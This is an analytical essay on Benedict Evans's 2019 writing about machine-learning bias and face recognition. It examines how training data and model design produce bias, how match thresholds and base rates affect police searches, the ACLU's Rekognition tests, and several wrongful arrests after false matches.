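# Benedict Evans's 2019 essays on AI bias and face recognition

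## The two essays and the debate they joined

In 2019 the technology analyst Benedict Evans published two essays about the harm machine learning might do, *Notes on AI Bias* on 15 April and *Face recognition and AI ethics* on 6 September. Machine learning means building a model by statistical analysis of examples instead of writing rules by hand. By 2019 companies were selling face recognition to police forces and trying out machine learning on job applications and medical images. Lawmakers, researchers, police and vendors disagreed about what could go wrong and who should prevent it.

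Evans came to the subject from business. He started as an equity analyst in investment banking and then held strategy jobs at the telecoms company Orange and the broadcasters Channel 4 and NBC Universal, according to the Computer History Museum's short profile, *Benedict Evans*. In February 2014 he joined Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture capital firm, and he was a partner there when he wrote both essays. When he announced the move, he said he would keep analysing the industry in public and help the firm find and support companies. The firm had backed Facebook, Skype and Twitter (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014, *Mobile is eating the world*), so it had a financial interest in the industry Evans wrote about.

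Most of his readers had to form a view of technology but didn't build it themselves. His weekly newsletter had 24,000 subscribers in 2014 and now has close to 200,000, by his own count in *Presentations*. He left the firm after six years, returned to London and now works as an independent analyst. In *What matters in tech?*, he lists Alphabet, Amazon, L'Oréal and Swiss Re among the companies that have hired him to speak.

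In the April essay, Evans argues that a system that finds patterns in examples may find the wrong ones, including some nobody meant to teach it, and that its makers may not notice. He expects most of the resulting harm to come from people and institutions, such as a vendor who does not understand the product, a buyer who does not ask questions, or staff who follow the system's output without question.

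In the September essay, Evans separates the fear that face recognition will fail from the fear that it will work. Better engineering and more sceptical users can reduce the failures. The second fear is that accurate systems will be used for purposes people dislike, and Evans treats this as a political matter on which reasonable people will differ. He thinks company ethics boards are necessary but insufficient, and he prefers laws about particular uses to a single law about the technology.

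The second essay also circulated under other titles. Upcarta lists it as *Face recognition and the ethics of AI* (2019), dated 9 September. Two days later, a blog published an extract as *Face Recognition, Bad People and Bad Data* (2019), with a three-point summary at the top. The extract ends after the full argument about failure, so readers who did not follow the link saw the argument about success only in the summary.

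### Learning from examples

Evans explains machine learning with a photograph of a cat. Until about 2013, a programmer who wanted software to recognise a cat would write steps by hand to find edges, detect eyes, analyse the texture of fur and count legs. The programmer then combined these steps, but the result never really worked. Evans compares this to making a mechanical horse, which is possible in theory but too complex in practice for anyone to describe. People recognise cats without effort but cannot explain how, so they cannot write down the steps.

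Machine learning turns the logic problem into a statistics problem. The developer collects training data, say a hundred thousand photos with a cat and a hundred thousand without, and labels each set. A statistical procedure then produces a model that separates the two sets, so the developer never has to describe what a cat looks like. Given a new photo, the model returns a score for how closely it resembles the cat photos.

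Because people didn't write the rule, however, they can't simply read it, and the two sets of photos may differ in ways unrelated to cats. Evans gives the examples of a sheep detector that responds to grass and a skin-cancer detector that responds to the rulers doctors place in their photographs.

### Matching faces

Face recognition covers two tasks. Verification checks one face against one stored image, as at passport control. Identification searches for one face among many stored images, as when police compare a suspect's picture with mugshots. Specialists also call these one-to-one and one-to-many matching, as does *Scan City* (2021).

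Live face recognition scans passers-by in real time against a list of wanted people, while retrospective face recognition searches stored images after the event. Evans supposes that most people accept its use in passport checks. He is much less sure about a patrol car whose cameras check every face within a hundred yards against a database of outstanding warrants, or about why searching old footage for one person seems more acceptable.

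In each of these cases, the software only converts faces into numbers and computes how similar two sets of numbers are. It reports a match when the similarity score is above a match threshold, which the operator can adjust. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches, in which the system reports two different people as the same person, while raising it causes the system to miss more of the people it should have found.

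The size of the search matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the threshold is set so that one comparison in 100,000 between two different people produces a false match. A passport gate makes a single comparison per traveller, so false matches are rare. A search through a million photographs makes a million comparisons and produces about ten false matches on average, even if the wanted person is not in the collection.

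In a sillier example from Evans, a computer asked for the closest match to a human face among photographs of cabbages will return one of the cabbages. A sensible threshold would reject that match. Evans warns against an interface that presents a "probably" as a "yes", because the officer looking at the screen then has no reason to doubt the match.

### Whether mathematics can be biased

Evans closes the April essay by calling it "completely false" that AI is maths and so cannot be biased, and "equally false" that machine learning is "inherently biased". He names nobody who held either view, but both had been in the news three months earlier.

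In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected member of the US Congress, said that algorithms carry racial inequities because the people who make them build in their own assumptions. Ryan Saavedra, a reporter for the conservative Daily Wire, replied on Twitter that she was calling algorithms racist although they "are driven by math". BreakerMag's *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Is Absolutely Right About Racist Algorithms* records the exchange.

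A mocking tweet is a poor example of the position, which has had more serious defenders. In December 2020 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote that decisions were passing from biased humans to algorithms "mathematically incapable of bias", and that a rational person should celebrate. The blog post *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020) reproduces the passage. The idea has some merit, because the arithmetic that fits a model involves no malice and applies the same procedure to every example.

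*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson 2022) documents a more careful version of this view, held by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. In June 2020, people were sharing an image from a photo-sharpening tool that had turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man. LeCun replied that such systems "are biased when data is biased." He said the developers had used mostly white faces, and that the same software would make everyone look African if it were trained on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, disagreed with him in a bitter public argument. LeCun accepted that the results can be biased but attributed the bias to the training data. Evans had written much the same in September 2019: "The maths can't be biased but the data can be." He accepts that the arithmetic is neutral but denies that this makes the results neutral.

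Part of the debate is about what "algorithm" means. Stinson points out that it can mean a piece of pure mathematics, a set of rules for a particular task, or a whole decision system in use at a school or police force. Few people deny that a hiring system can discriminate, and nobody seriously claims that addition is racist. The dispute worth having is about the second sense, and Stinson's example is alphabetical order. School boards in the Toronto area used it to assign pupils to online classes in 2020, then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The list of names contained no error to correct, and the harm came from the rule in combination with the task and the shortage.

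The opposite slogan also appeared in popular writing, in Bush's (2019) *Of course algorithms are racist. They're made by people*, which began with soap dispensers whose sensors fail to respond to dark skin. If the argument is only that flawed people make flawed tools, Evans can fairly answer that people can also choose better examples and test what they have built.

A harder argument came from Luke Stark, a researcher at Microsoft who stressed that he was writing for himself. Stark (2019), in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, starts from the fact that these systems assign numbers to schematic features of the face and compare them. Stark argues that societies have long constructed race, and ranked people by it, by measuring and sorting bodies in this way. Even a system that mapped every face perfectly would therefore remain "irredeemably discriminatory". Stark's essay appeared in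 the same month as *Notes on AI Bias*. Evans's point that the patterns depend on the data, made in reply to the slogan, does not answer Stark's argument, because Stark is willing to suppose that the system makes no errors.

Stark's argument is narrower than the slogan. It concerns machines that measure human faces, so it doesn't apply to Evans's example of a model that predicts gas turbine failures. It is also stronger for systems that sort people into groups than for a passport gate, which compares two pictures and needs no racial category. Stark would reply that comparison and ranking are technically inseparable, but that is hard to accept in the case of a passport gate.

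Bellovin (2019) had already taken a middle position too in *Yes, "algorithms" can be biased. Here's why*, defending Ocasio-Cortez as "basically right" while tracing the problem to training data. In the version on Columbia Engineering's site, Bellovin went further than Evans on the remedy. Bellovin wanted developers to test systems for disparate impact (unequal results for different groups, whatever anyone intended) and wanted the standard to be higher when the consequences are more serious. Bellovin granted that human decisions are biased too, but argued that people trust computers more than they should and that a computer can make far more mistakes per second.

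### Bans, rules and deployment

The debate over face recognition was about what governments should do, and it was moving quickly. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger had called for a total ban in August 2018. According to Stark, they argued that people cannot easily hide or change their faces, that databases linking faces to names already exist, that cameras are cheap and widespread, and that faces are central to social life. All of these reasons would apply even to a system that made no mistakes. Stark wanted face recognition banned for almost all practical purposes, with narrow exceptions such as aids for blind people.

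San Francisco barred its own agencies from using face recognition in May 2019, and in August Bernie Sanders became the first 2020 presidential candidate to propose banning its use in policing. GZERO Media (2019) reported his proposal alongside a British parliamentary committee's call for a moratorium. In October the researcher Joy Buolamwini urged Massachusetts to adopt a moratorium too. Her testimony (Buolamwini, 2019) cited both critical flaws in the software and the threat of surveillance to civil liberties.

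Others wanted regulation without a ban. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The "plutonium of AI"* (2019) gives the search for a missing child as a use that this camp wanted to keep. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had called for regulation in July 2018, citing the rules for cars, air safety, food and medicines as models. Evans belongs in this camp, though he doubted that one law could sensibly cover unlocking a phone, spotting loyalty-card holders in a supermarket and running police cameras.

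Police and vendors, meanwhile, wanted to use the technology they already had. New York's police commissioner, James O'Neill, argued in June 2019 that face recognition generates leads, clears people wrongly accused and helps identify the missing, and that it would be an injustice not to use it. Biometric Update's *NY Police Chief argues facial recognition improves safety without infringing rights* summarises his argument. The NYPD reported that its specialists received 9,850 requests for comparison that year and found 2,510 possible matches, about one for every four requests. These figures do not measure how many of the matches were correct. The department treats a match as a lead, not as grounds for arrest.

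Supporters also felt that they were losing the public argument. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, complained in an event announcement, *The Value of Facial Recognition in Law Enforcement* (2019), that police voices were under-represented in the debate. Researchers at MIT and the University of Toronto had found that Amazon's software mistook darker-skinned women for men 31 per cent of the time, but GeekWire's *AOC vs. Amazon* (2019) reports that Matt Wood, an Amazon manager, disputed the findings. Guessing a person's gender is a different task from verifying someone's identity or identifying an unknown face, so a high error rate on it does not by itself show how often a police search would be wrong.

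### How readers received the essays

The essays drew praise from investors and industry, the readers Evans usually wrote for. Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, told readers of his newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, that Evans had "for now, the definitive take" on regulating face recognition. Clifford liked the historical comparison with databases, Evans's refusal to reduce the subject to China against everyone else, and the questions he offered for judging particular uses. In the biometrics trade press, Biometric Update's *High traffic identification tops this week's biometrics and digital ID news* recommended the September essay as "thorough and thoughtful". Donnelly had already written approvingly of the April essay in *The artificial intelligence bias*, on the blog of a Toronto property developer. We can learn little from this praise about how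 people who wanted a ban received the argument.

The most useful response was Nathanael Fast's *AI and the Nature of Bias*, published by the Psychology of Technology Institute on 1 May 2019. Fast built on Evans's account of pattern-finding and asked what happens when a model links a trait with a group. If the link is absent from the training data, engineers can adjust the model. If it is in the data but not in the world, they can collect better data. The difficult case is a link that exists in the world because society is unequal. The data may then be accurate and the model may reproduce it faithfully, so the harm depends on how someone uses the result.

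Fast's difficult case bears on all three main disputes between Evans and his critics. The first is whether the data explains bias, as Evans and LeCun mostly held, or whether some bias would survive perfect data, as Stinson and Stark maintain. The second is where the fault lies. Evans called the harm a "human" problem, while Stark considers face recognition toxic regardless of its makers' intentions. The third is whether the law should restrict the technology, an industry or a particular use, which Evans describes as finding the right "level of abstraction". He would restrict particular uses, while campaigners want to ban the technology itself.

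## How bias gets into a model, and whether the data explains it

Evans bases his account of bias on the fact that two sets of training photographs never differ only in the thing the developer cares about, and that the statistical procedure will use any difference that separates them. He uses a model for detecting skin cancer to show what could go wrong with the training examples.

If the photographs include too few people with dark skin, the model may make more mistakes on dark skin. This is sample bias, a mismatch between the examples collected and the cases the model will be used on. Evans thinks it may be one of the easier faults to look for, because developers know, or ought to know, that their data may be skewed between groups of people.

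The photographs might also contain an object that has nothing to do with disease, such as a ruler. The sheep detector goes wrong in the same way, because the grass in its pictures is more prominent than the animals. The ruler and the grass both create spurious correlations, patterns that separate the examples but have no real connection with what the model should detect. A person looking through the photographs ignores the rulers, but the model has no way to tell that they are irrelevant.

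Other differences are invisible. Suppose a clinic photographed diseased skin under incandescent light and healthy skin under fluorescent light, or a phone update changed the noise reduction between the two sessions. Nobody would spot this in the pictures, but a model could use it. This is plausible because models can predict demographic traits from chest X-rays in which clinical experts cannot recognise them. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) reports that a model trained on skin images with all information about the lesion removed could still classify them, so it was relying on something other than the disease.

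In Evans's last case, the pattern in the data is true. Women may be safer drivers on average, but some jurisdictions forbid insurers to charge them less. An insurer could delete first names from its records and still have a model that infers gender from a proxy, a feature that reveals a trait after the trait itself has been removed. The insurer might find out only when a regulator analysed its quotes and fined it. Collecting more data would not help, because the pattern is correct. Even the first letter of a surname can be a proxy. Stinson calculated from the 2000 US census that 6.8 per cent of people identifying as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75 per cent of white people.

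### The skin-cancer and Amazon cases

The ruler story probably goes back to Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a reply to two letters about automated diagnosis in a dermatology journal. In Evans's version, the photographs of cancer had rulers in them and the photographs of healthy skin had none. The difference was much smaller in a widely used public collection. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) gives a rough count of rulers or other measures in 13 per cent of its cancerous images and 5 per cent of its benign ones. The benign images also showed lesions, not healthy skin.

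If there were equal numbers of cancerous and benign images, the rule "ruler means cancer" would be right for only 54 per cent of the images with rulers. The networks still used the rulers as one clue among many. Evans therefore exaggerates the contrast but, if anything, understates the problem, since even a weak spurious correlation is enough to influence a model.

Evans's account of Amazon's recruiting tool needs more correction. The original report, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), relies on five people familiar with the project. Amazon's team began work in 2014 and built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, covering about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. By 2015 the company had realised that the system did not treat male and female candidates for technical jobs alike.

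Evans writes that Amazon's hiring system learned from examples of "successful hires", who were mostly men because Amazon's workforce was. According to Dastin, the examples were résumés submitted over ten years, most of them from men. Evans also speculates that the system picked up subtle signs, such as school sports or the way women describe their achievements. Some signs were much cruder, such as the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", which the models penalised. They also marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon neutralised those terms but could not be sure the models would not find others. Evans was right that vocabulary mattered too, because the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

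Evans adds that Amazon never put the system into production. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources said the recruiters never relied on the rankings alone. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, its results were almost random, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. We can learn little from such a poor tool about how a competent hiring model would behave, but it does show why deleting a few words does not remove gender from a résumé.

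### The turbine example

Evans insists that the problem is not confined to people, and his best example is a gas turbine. A manufacturer collects readings from a thousand turbines that were about to fail and a thousand that were working well. By coincidence, 75 per cent of the failing turbines have a Siemens sensor, against 12 per cent of the sound ones. Evans says the system will build a model that spots Siemens sensors. He doesn't calculate how accurate it would be, but on his figures the rule "Siemens means failing" correctly labels 750 failing turbines and 880 sound ones, which is 1,630 out of 2,000, or 81.5 per cent.

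If the sensor has no connection with failure, it will be equally common among failing and sound turbines, and the rule will do no better than chance in use. If 40 per cent of each group carry the sensor, the rule catches 40 per cent of the failing turbines and clears 60 per cent of the sound ones. With equal numbers of each, it is right 50 per cent of the time, and this figure is the same whatever share of turbines carries the sensor.

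The usual test would not reveal this. Developers normally check the finished model on examples they held back from training, but the held-back turbines come from the same collection, so the rule would score about 81.5 per cent on those too. To find the fault, the manufacturer would have to test the model on turbines gathered in some other way, or work out which features it was using.

In Evans's turbine example, the problem is how the manufacturer assembled the data. Every reading could be accurate and every label correct, so "garbage in, garbage out" is a poor summary of his view.

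Evans also describes a fault that may lie in the model's design rather than in its examples. A model that is good at finding cancer on pale skin might be worse on dark skin because its structure suits the features of one and not the other. He imagines a system that is 98 per cent accurate for one group and 91 per cent for another, without its makers realising. The second group's error rate would be four and a half times as high. If that group made up a tenth of patients, overall accuracy would still be 97.3 per cent, and a developer who checked only the average would think the model excellent. This passage is hard to reconcile with the end of the same essay, where Evans writes that "what patterns depends on the data", because his example suggests that they also depend on the design.

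### Bias outside the data

In the reply to Evans for the Psychology of Technology Institute, Fast discussed the skin-cancer figures and argued that the algorithm's developers had defined the problem too broadly. They had set out to detect skin cancer in general, when cancers on different skins may need different models. Fast did not blame the algorithm, which might beat human doctors across the whole population, or the sample, since a representative sample will always contain fewer members of a minority.

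Fast also pointed to the labels. If the people labelling photographs tend to read neutral black faces as angry, a model trained on their judgements will do the same, because it learns to reproduce those judgements rather than to recognise anger. Withholding race from a model that predicts crime is not enough either, because the model can infer it from names or birthplaces. Preventing this may make the predictions less accurate, at least in the short term.

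The dispute between LeCun and Gebru was about how much of this bias a better dataset could fix. LeCun's prediction about training the photo-sharpening tool on pictures from Senegal is plausible. If correct, it would show that the data determines which group the tool favours, but not that representative data makes the tool fair. Many different faces look the same when blurred, and a tool that returns only the most typical one will favour the largest group, even if its training photographs match the population exactly. Its designers could avoid this by changing the tool, rather than the data, so that it returns several candidates.

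Stinson argues that bias can enter when someone chooses the problem, collects the data, designs the algorithm, builds the model or puts it to use. One of Stinson's examples is the model that adjusted British pupils' grades in 2020, when final exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It tied each pupil's grade to the school's past results, so a pupil at a school that had never produced an A* could not receive one. Stinson attributes the injustice to how closely the model made individuals follow their school's record, rather than to the training data, since the data covered every school and exam results are arguably less biased than teachers' grades.

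Stinson gives a clearer example with artificial data, which rules out data collection as the source of the bias. The k-means method sorts points into a chosen number of clusters by minimising the total distance between the points and their cluster's centre. The example dataset has one large, scattered group and one small group some way off. If a user requests two clusters, the method places both centres inside the large group, because that shortens the most distances, and treats the small group as outliers. A simple change to the quantity being minimised gives each group its own centre. Many models similarly favour the majority because their designers aim for the highest average accuracy, and the majority contributes most to an average.

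Evans could reply that people choose these objectives, so the result is still "up to us". That is a fair point about responsibility, but Stinson's argument is about where the bias arises. Correcting the data would not have removed it in the grading and clustering examples.

### Experiments on data and design

Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups tried to separate the effects of data and design. Most used image models that are now old, so the direction of their results is more useful than the exact numbers.

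In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues tested whether a model can link a group with an outcome more strongly than its training data does. They took standard collections of small pictures, divided the categories at random into "positive" and "negative", and inverted some of the pictures to create an artificial group. They could set the bias exactly by choosing how many pictures of each kind to invert. At one setting they inverted 20 per cent of the positive pictures and 80 per cent of the negative ones. If there are equal numbers of both, 20 per cent of the inverted pictures are positive. A model that called only 15 per cent of the inverted pictures positive would amplify the bias by five percentage points.

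The models added no bias when the data had none, but they consistently amplified a moderate amount. Amplification was strongest early in training, and very small and very large models amplified bias more than those in between. It also depended on what was easiest to recognise. Inversion is easier to spot than the object in the picture, so the models relied on it first. When Hall and colleagues swapped the two, so that the models had to predict inversion, the models reduced the bias early in training instead. LeCun's explanation is right for this set-up to the extent that the data must contain some bias for the models to amplify, but the models did more than copy that bias.

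Face recognition is a closer test of the dispute. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2022), Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues trained 29 network designs in 355 runs on two large collections of faces, using equal numbers of men and women. For each photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the model placed closer to it than another picture of the same person, then compared the average count for men and women. The gap varied between designs, and models with low error rates did not reliably have small gaps. Among the reasonably accurate models, the correlation between error rate and gap was only 0.11 on one collection and 0.29 on the other.

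They then ran an automated search for designs that did well on both measures. When they combined one of these designs with an existing correction method, the gap fell from 2.18 to 0.03, although the error rate rose from 3.25 to 5.20 per cent. Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is "inherent" to the design of a network. Their evidence clearly shows that a designer can change the gap without changing the data, but this is a weaker claim. Part of the gap could still come from the data, because equal numbers of men and women do not guarantee equally good photographs.

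Compressing a model so that it runs on a phone can also raise its error rate more for some groups than for others. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained models to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Removing 95 per cent of a model's weights reduced overall accuracy only from 94.7 to 93.4 per cent, but the rate at which it wrongly called men blond rose by half, compared with a 6 per cent rise for women. The rate for men started below 1 per cent, so the extra harm was small. The disparity was much larger before compression, when the models missed 63 per cent of blond men and 19 per cent of blond women. Blond men made up 0.85 per cent of the training examples and blond women 14 per cent, the sort of imbalance Evans had in mind.

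In *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022) kept one design and changed the racial mix of training faces instead. The table gives the percentage of photo pairs that four of their models judged correctly. The group labels are the dataset's own.

| Faces used in training | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
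| Caucasian only | 74.5 | 77.7 | 92.4 | 84.3 |
| African only | 89.8 | 78.8 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| All four groups equally | 94.9 | 94.4 | 97.0 | 95.5 |
| Larger collection, 76% Caucasian | 96.8 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |

Accuracy on African faces was 20 points lower when the model trained only on Caucasian faces than when it trained on all four groups equally. But equal numbers still left a gap of 2.6 points between Asian and Caucasian faces, which Kolla and Savadamuthu attribute partly to image quality. Training on the larger, unbalanced collection improved accuracy for every group but left the same 2.6-point gap. Because fewer errors remained, that gap was larger in relative terms. The error rate for Asian faces was nearly twice that for Caucasian faces with balanced training, and more than three and a half times with the larger collection. Which dataset is fairer depends on whether we care more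 about how many mistakes the model makes or how evenly they are spread across groups.

Medical researchers still think the sample is worth fixing. *Revolutionizing melanoma detection through AI and diversified data* (Zheng, 2026) reports that a Stanford group is using more diverse datasets to make melanoma detection work for more kinds of patients.

A randomised experiment also supports Evans. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to predict people's scores on a maths test from biographical details. Some engineers received data with realistic gaps in who was included, and others received data without those gaps. Some of those with the flawed data also got a reminder about bias, and others got the reminder plus technical advice.

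The flawed data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with better data also worked longer, which accounted for a third of the benefit. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. The reminder made predictions more accurate but did little to reduce bias. Most engineers did not follow the technical advice, although those who understood it did reduce bias. These results count heavily against the slogan that algorithms are biased because their programmers are. They are less relevant to Stinson's argument, because the researchers had already chosen the problem and given the engineers an objective test score to predict.

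Evans's list of ways examples can mislead a model holds up well, and so does his denial that machine learning is inherently biased. His statement that the patterns depend on the data is too simple, because they also depend on the model's design, its training and what the developer chooses to have it predict.

### When biased decisions favour the group they harmed

A model can even end up biased in the opposite direction from its training data, contrary to the popular phrase "bias in, bias out". *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows this with a mathematical model of police searches. An officer searches someone when the estimated chance of finding contraband reaches a threshold, *c*. A biased officer uses a lower threshold for African Americans, *c* − *τ*, where *τ* measures the bias. Officers also act on things they do not record, such as nervous behaviour, and the records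 show who was carrying contraband only among the people they searched.

Suppose, for example, that half of white people and half of African Americans look nervous, and that in both groups 40 per cent of nervous people and 10 per cent of calm people carry contraband. The true rate is then 25 per cent in both groups. If officers search white people only when the chance of finding contraband is at least 30 per cent, they search just the nervous ones and find contraband on 40 per cent of them. If bias lowers that threshold to 10 per cent for African Americans, officers search all of them and find contraband on 25 per cent. A model trained on these searches, with no record of nervousness, will rate white people as the greater risk.

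Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. In their model, the more biased the officers are, the more lenient the resulting rule is towards African Americans. The same can happen in hiring. If managers accept only exceptional black applicants, the records of those they hired will make black applicants in general look better than they are.

The result disappears if the developer predicts something else from the same police work:

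| What the model predicts | White people | African Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among those searched | 40% | 25% |
| Whether an officer would search | 50% | 100% |
| Contraband, counting everyone not searched as carrying none | 20% | 25% |

In the last two rows, the model inherits the officers' bias, which matches the popular phrase. Reversal also requires honest records, so it would fail if officers planted or ignored evidence. The reversal result is a theorem, so it has not become outdated as the image experiments have, but it applies only where its assumptions hold. Dastin does not state what outcome Amazon's models predicted, so the recruiting case cannot show which pattern is more common in hiring.

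Evans wrote that people control both the data and how they use it. Here the use matters more, because the officers' conduct is the same in all three rows and the developer's choice of what to predict determines which group looks more dangerous.

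## Whether the fault lies in the tool or in the people who use it

Once a biased model is in use, somebody has to notice its mistakes. Evans thinks relational databases raised similar problems when, from the 1970s, they let governments and companies link and search records on a huge scale. People worried then about bad data and hidden prejudice, and databases did go wrong. Some errors came from bad data, as when a tax office misspelled a name. Others came from bad assumptions in the software, as when a security researcher registered NULL as his number plate and, he said, received hundreds of other people's parking tickets.

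The last part of the comparison is about staff who lack the training or authority to recognise a mistake. Evans describes a fault at the car-hire company Hertz that led police to arrest customers for driving stolen cars. In one case, the officer who stopped the driver knew that a database could be wrong and had the authority to check. Evans considers that knowledge and authority more valuable than any promise by engineers not to make mistakes. He proposes teaching engineers, police officers, lawyers and judges that the computer may be wrong.

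Evans predicts that bias in machine learning will cause roughly the same kinds of trouble as databases did and will be about as easy to discover. He pictures the careless vendor as a "third tier" contractor that assembles free components, rather than a leading research group. Its customer is impressed by the word "AI" and tells minimum-wage staff to follow the system's output.

He also compares these systems to a washing machine. If someone puts dishes in it, it will wash them, and nobody would call it biased against dishes. The comparison fits a buyer who uses a model for the wrong job, but it fits less well with his example of a skin-cancer model that performs worse on one group of patients, because a doctor would be using that model as intended. A washing machine that cleaned one family's clothes and tore another's would be defective even if both families understood it well.

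### What a match means

When a system shows a "probably" as a "yes", people easily believe it because, as Evans points out, they are used to computers that give definite answers, such as whether a credit card is valid.

Suppose a live system scans 100,000 passers-by, 10 of whom are wanted. It detects 90 per cent of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. That gives 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Only about one in twelve alerts is correct, even though the system clears 99.9 per cent of the people who aren't wanted. The table shows how that proportion changes if the crowd contains more wanted people or the software makes fewer false matches.

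| Wanted people in the crowd | Others wrongly flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Chance that an alert is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

The first two rows describe the same software at the same setting. An alert is far more trustworthy in the second row because more wanted people walked past. Neither the officer nor the software can determine how many did.

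Evans's "probably" is therefore too generous. In a case against police in Florida, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, explains in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that a "93% match" is a similarity score, not a 93 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, however high the scores.

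An arrest in Reno, Nevada, shows what can happen when people misread a match score. A casino's face recognition system flagged Jason Killinger as a "100 percent match" for a man the casino had banned, and police arrested him in September 2023. He was carrying several identity documents in his own name, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, which adds that no algorithm can match a person with complete certainty.

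### Politicians and mugshots

In July 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to search 25,000 arrest photographs for every member of Congress. The software wrongly matched 28 members, according to *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018). The test cost $12.33. People of colour made up nearly 40 per cent of the false matches but only 20 per cent of Congress.

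The ACLU of Northern California announced a similar result for the state's legislature in August 2019. The software wrongly matched 26 of 120 lawmakers, more than half of them people of colour. One was Phil Ting, whose bill would ban face recognition in police body cameras. Vice reported that this test also used 25,000 arrest photographs and Rekognition's default threshold of 80 per cent.

Amazon's main objection was to the confidence threshold. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) reproduces part of its reply. Amazon said that 80 per cent suits many general uses but is wrong for public safety, for which it recommended 99 per cent. It also said that it had searched for members of Congress among more than 850,000 faces at the higher setting and found no false matches. In ACLU of Northern California's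 *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*, Snow answered that 80 per cent was Amazon's own default. Route Fifty's *Facial Recognition Software Incorrectly Flags 26 State Lawmakers as Criminals, ACLU Says* (2019) reports that Amazon also called the ACLU's 2019 method unfair.

Evans describes "a couple of recent publicity stunts" of this kind without naming the ACLU. He writes that they look like sabotage to a computer scientist, because the testers chose a skewed set of photographs and a low threshold, then presented a weak resemblance as a match. He compares this to driving a car into a wall and announcing that it crashed. But he thinks the stunts were useful, since many people assume that a computer doing maths cannot be wrong, and somebody will sell a badly made system to a small police department on that assumption.

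Evans is right about the threshold but unfair to the testers. He describes them as training a system on mugshots alone, but Amazon had already trained the software, and the ACLU only supplied photographs of the kind police search. The ACLU also used Amazon's default setting, as an inexperienced buyer might, rather than choosing an unusually low one. The tests therefore came close to Evans's scenario, except that the vendor was one of the largest technology companies in the world.

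The tests are weaker evidence of racial bias in the model. Nearly 40 per cent of the 28 politicians wrongly matched were people of colour, but that is only 11 people. If the arrest photographs also included a disproportionate number of people of colour, politicians of colour would have had more lookalikes among them, even if the software treated every group equally.

### Wrongful arrests

According to the ACLU's complaint in Florida, there were 15 publicly known cases in the United States up to July 2026 in which police wrongly arrested someone after relying on a false match. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) has since described the arrest in Jacksonville of a 38-year-old man it calls "Nick". If he is not already on the ACLU's list, the count is at least 16.

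The complaint concerns Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman whom police arrested in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. The software had listed him as a possible match for a man in grainy security footage, and a restaurant employee then picked him out of a set of photos. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), police did not tell the court that another employee had called the suspect a "regular", or that a search of number-plate records had found no sign of Dillon's car nearby. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. These are one side's allegations, but an ordinary investigation should have avoided the failures they describe.

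Other cases are similar. Yu and Wessler report in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* that Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the suspect. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent six months in jail, and that her lawsuit alleges police in North Dakota treated the match itself as grounds for arrest.

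The case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, shows how a possible match can become a firm identification as it passes from person to person. A bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the identification came from face recognition software, but did not say who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her. Detectives compared the photographs and thought they looked alike. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail, as Yu and Wessler recount.

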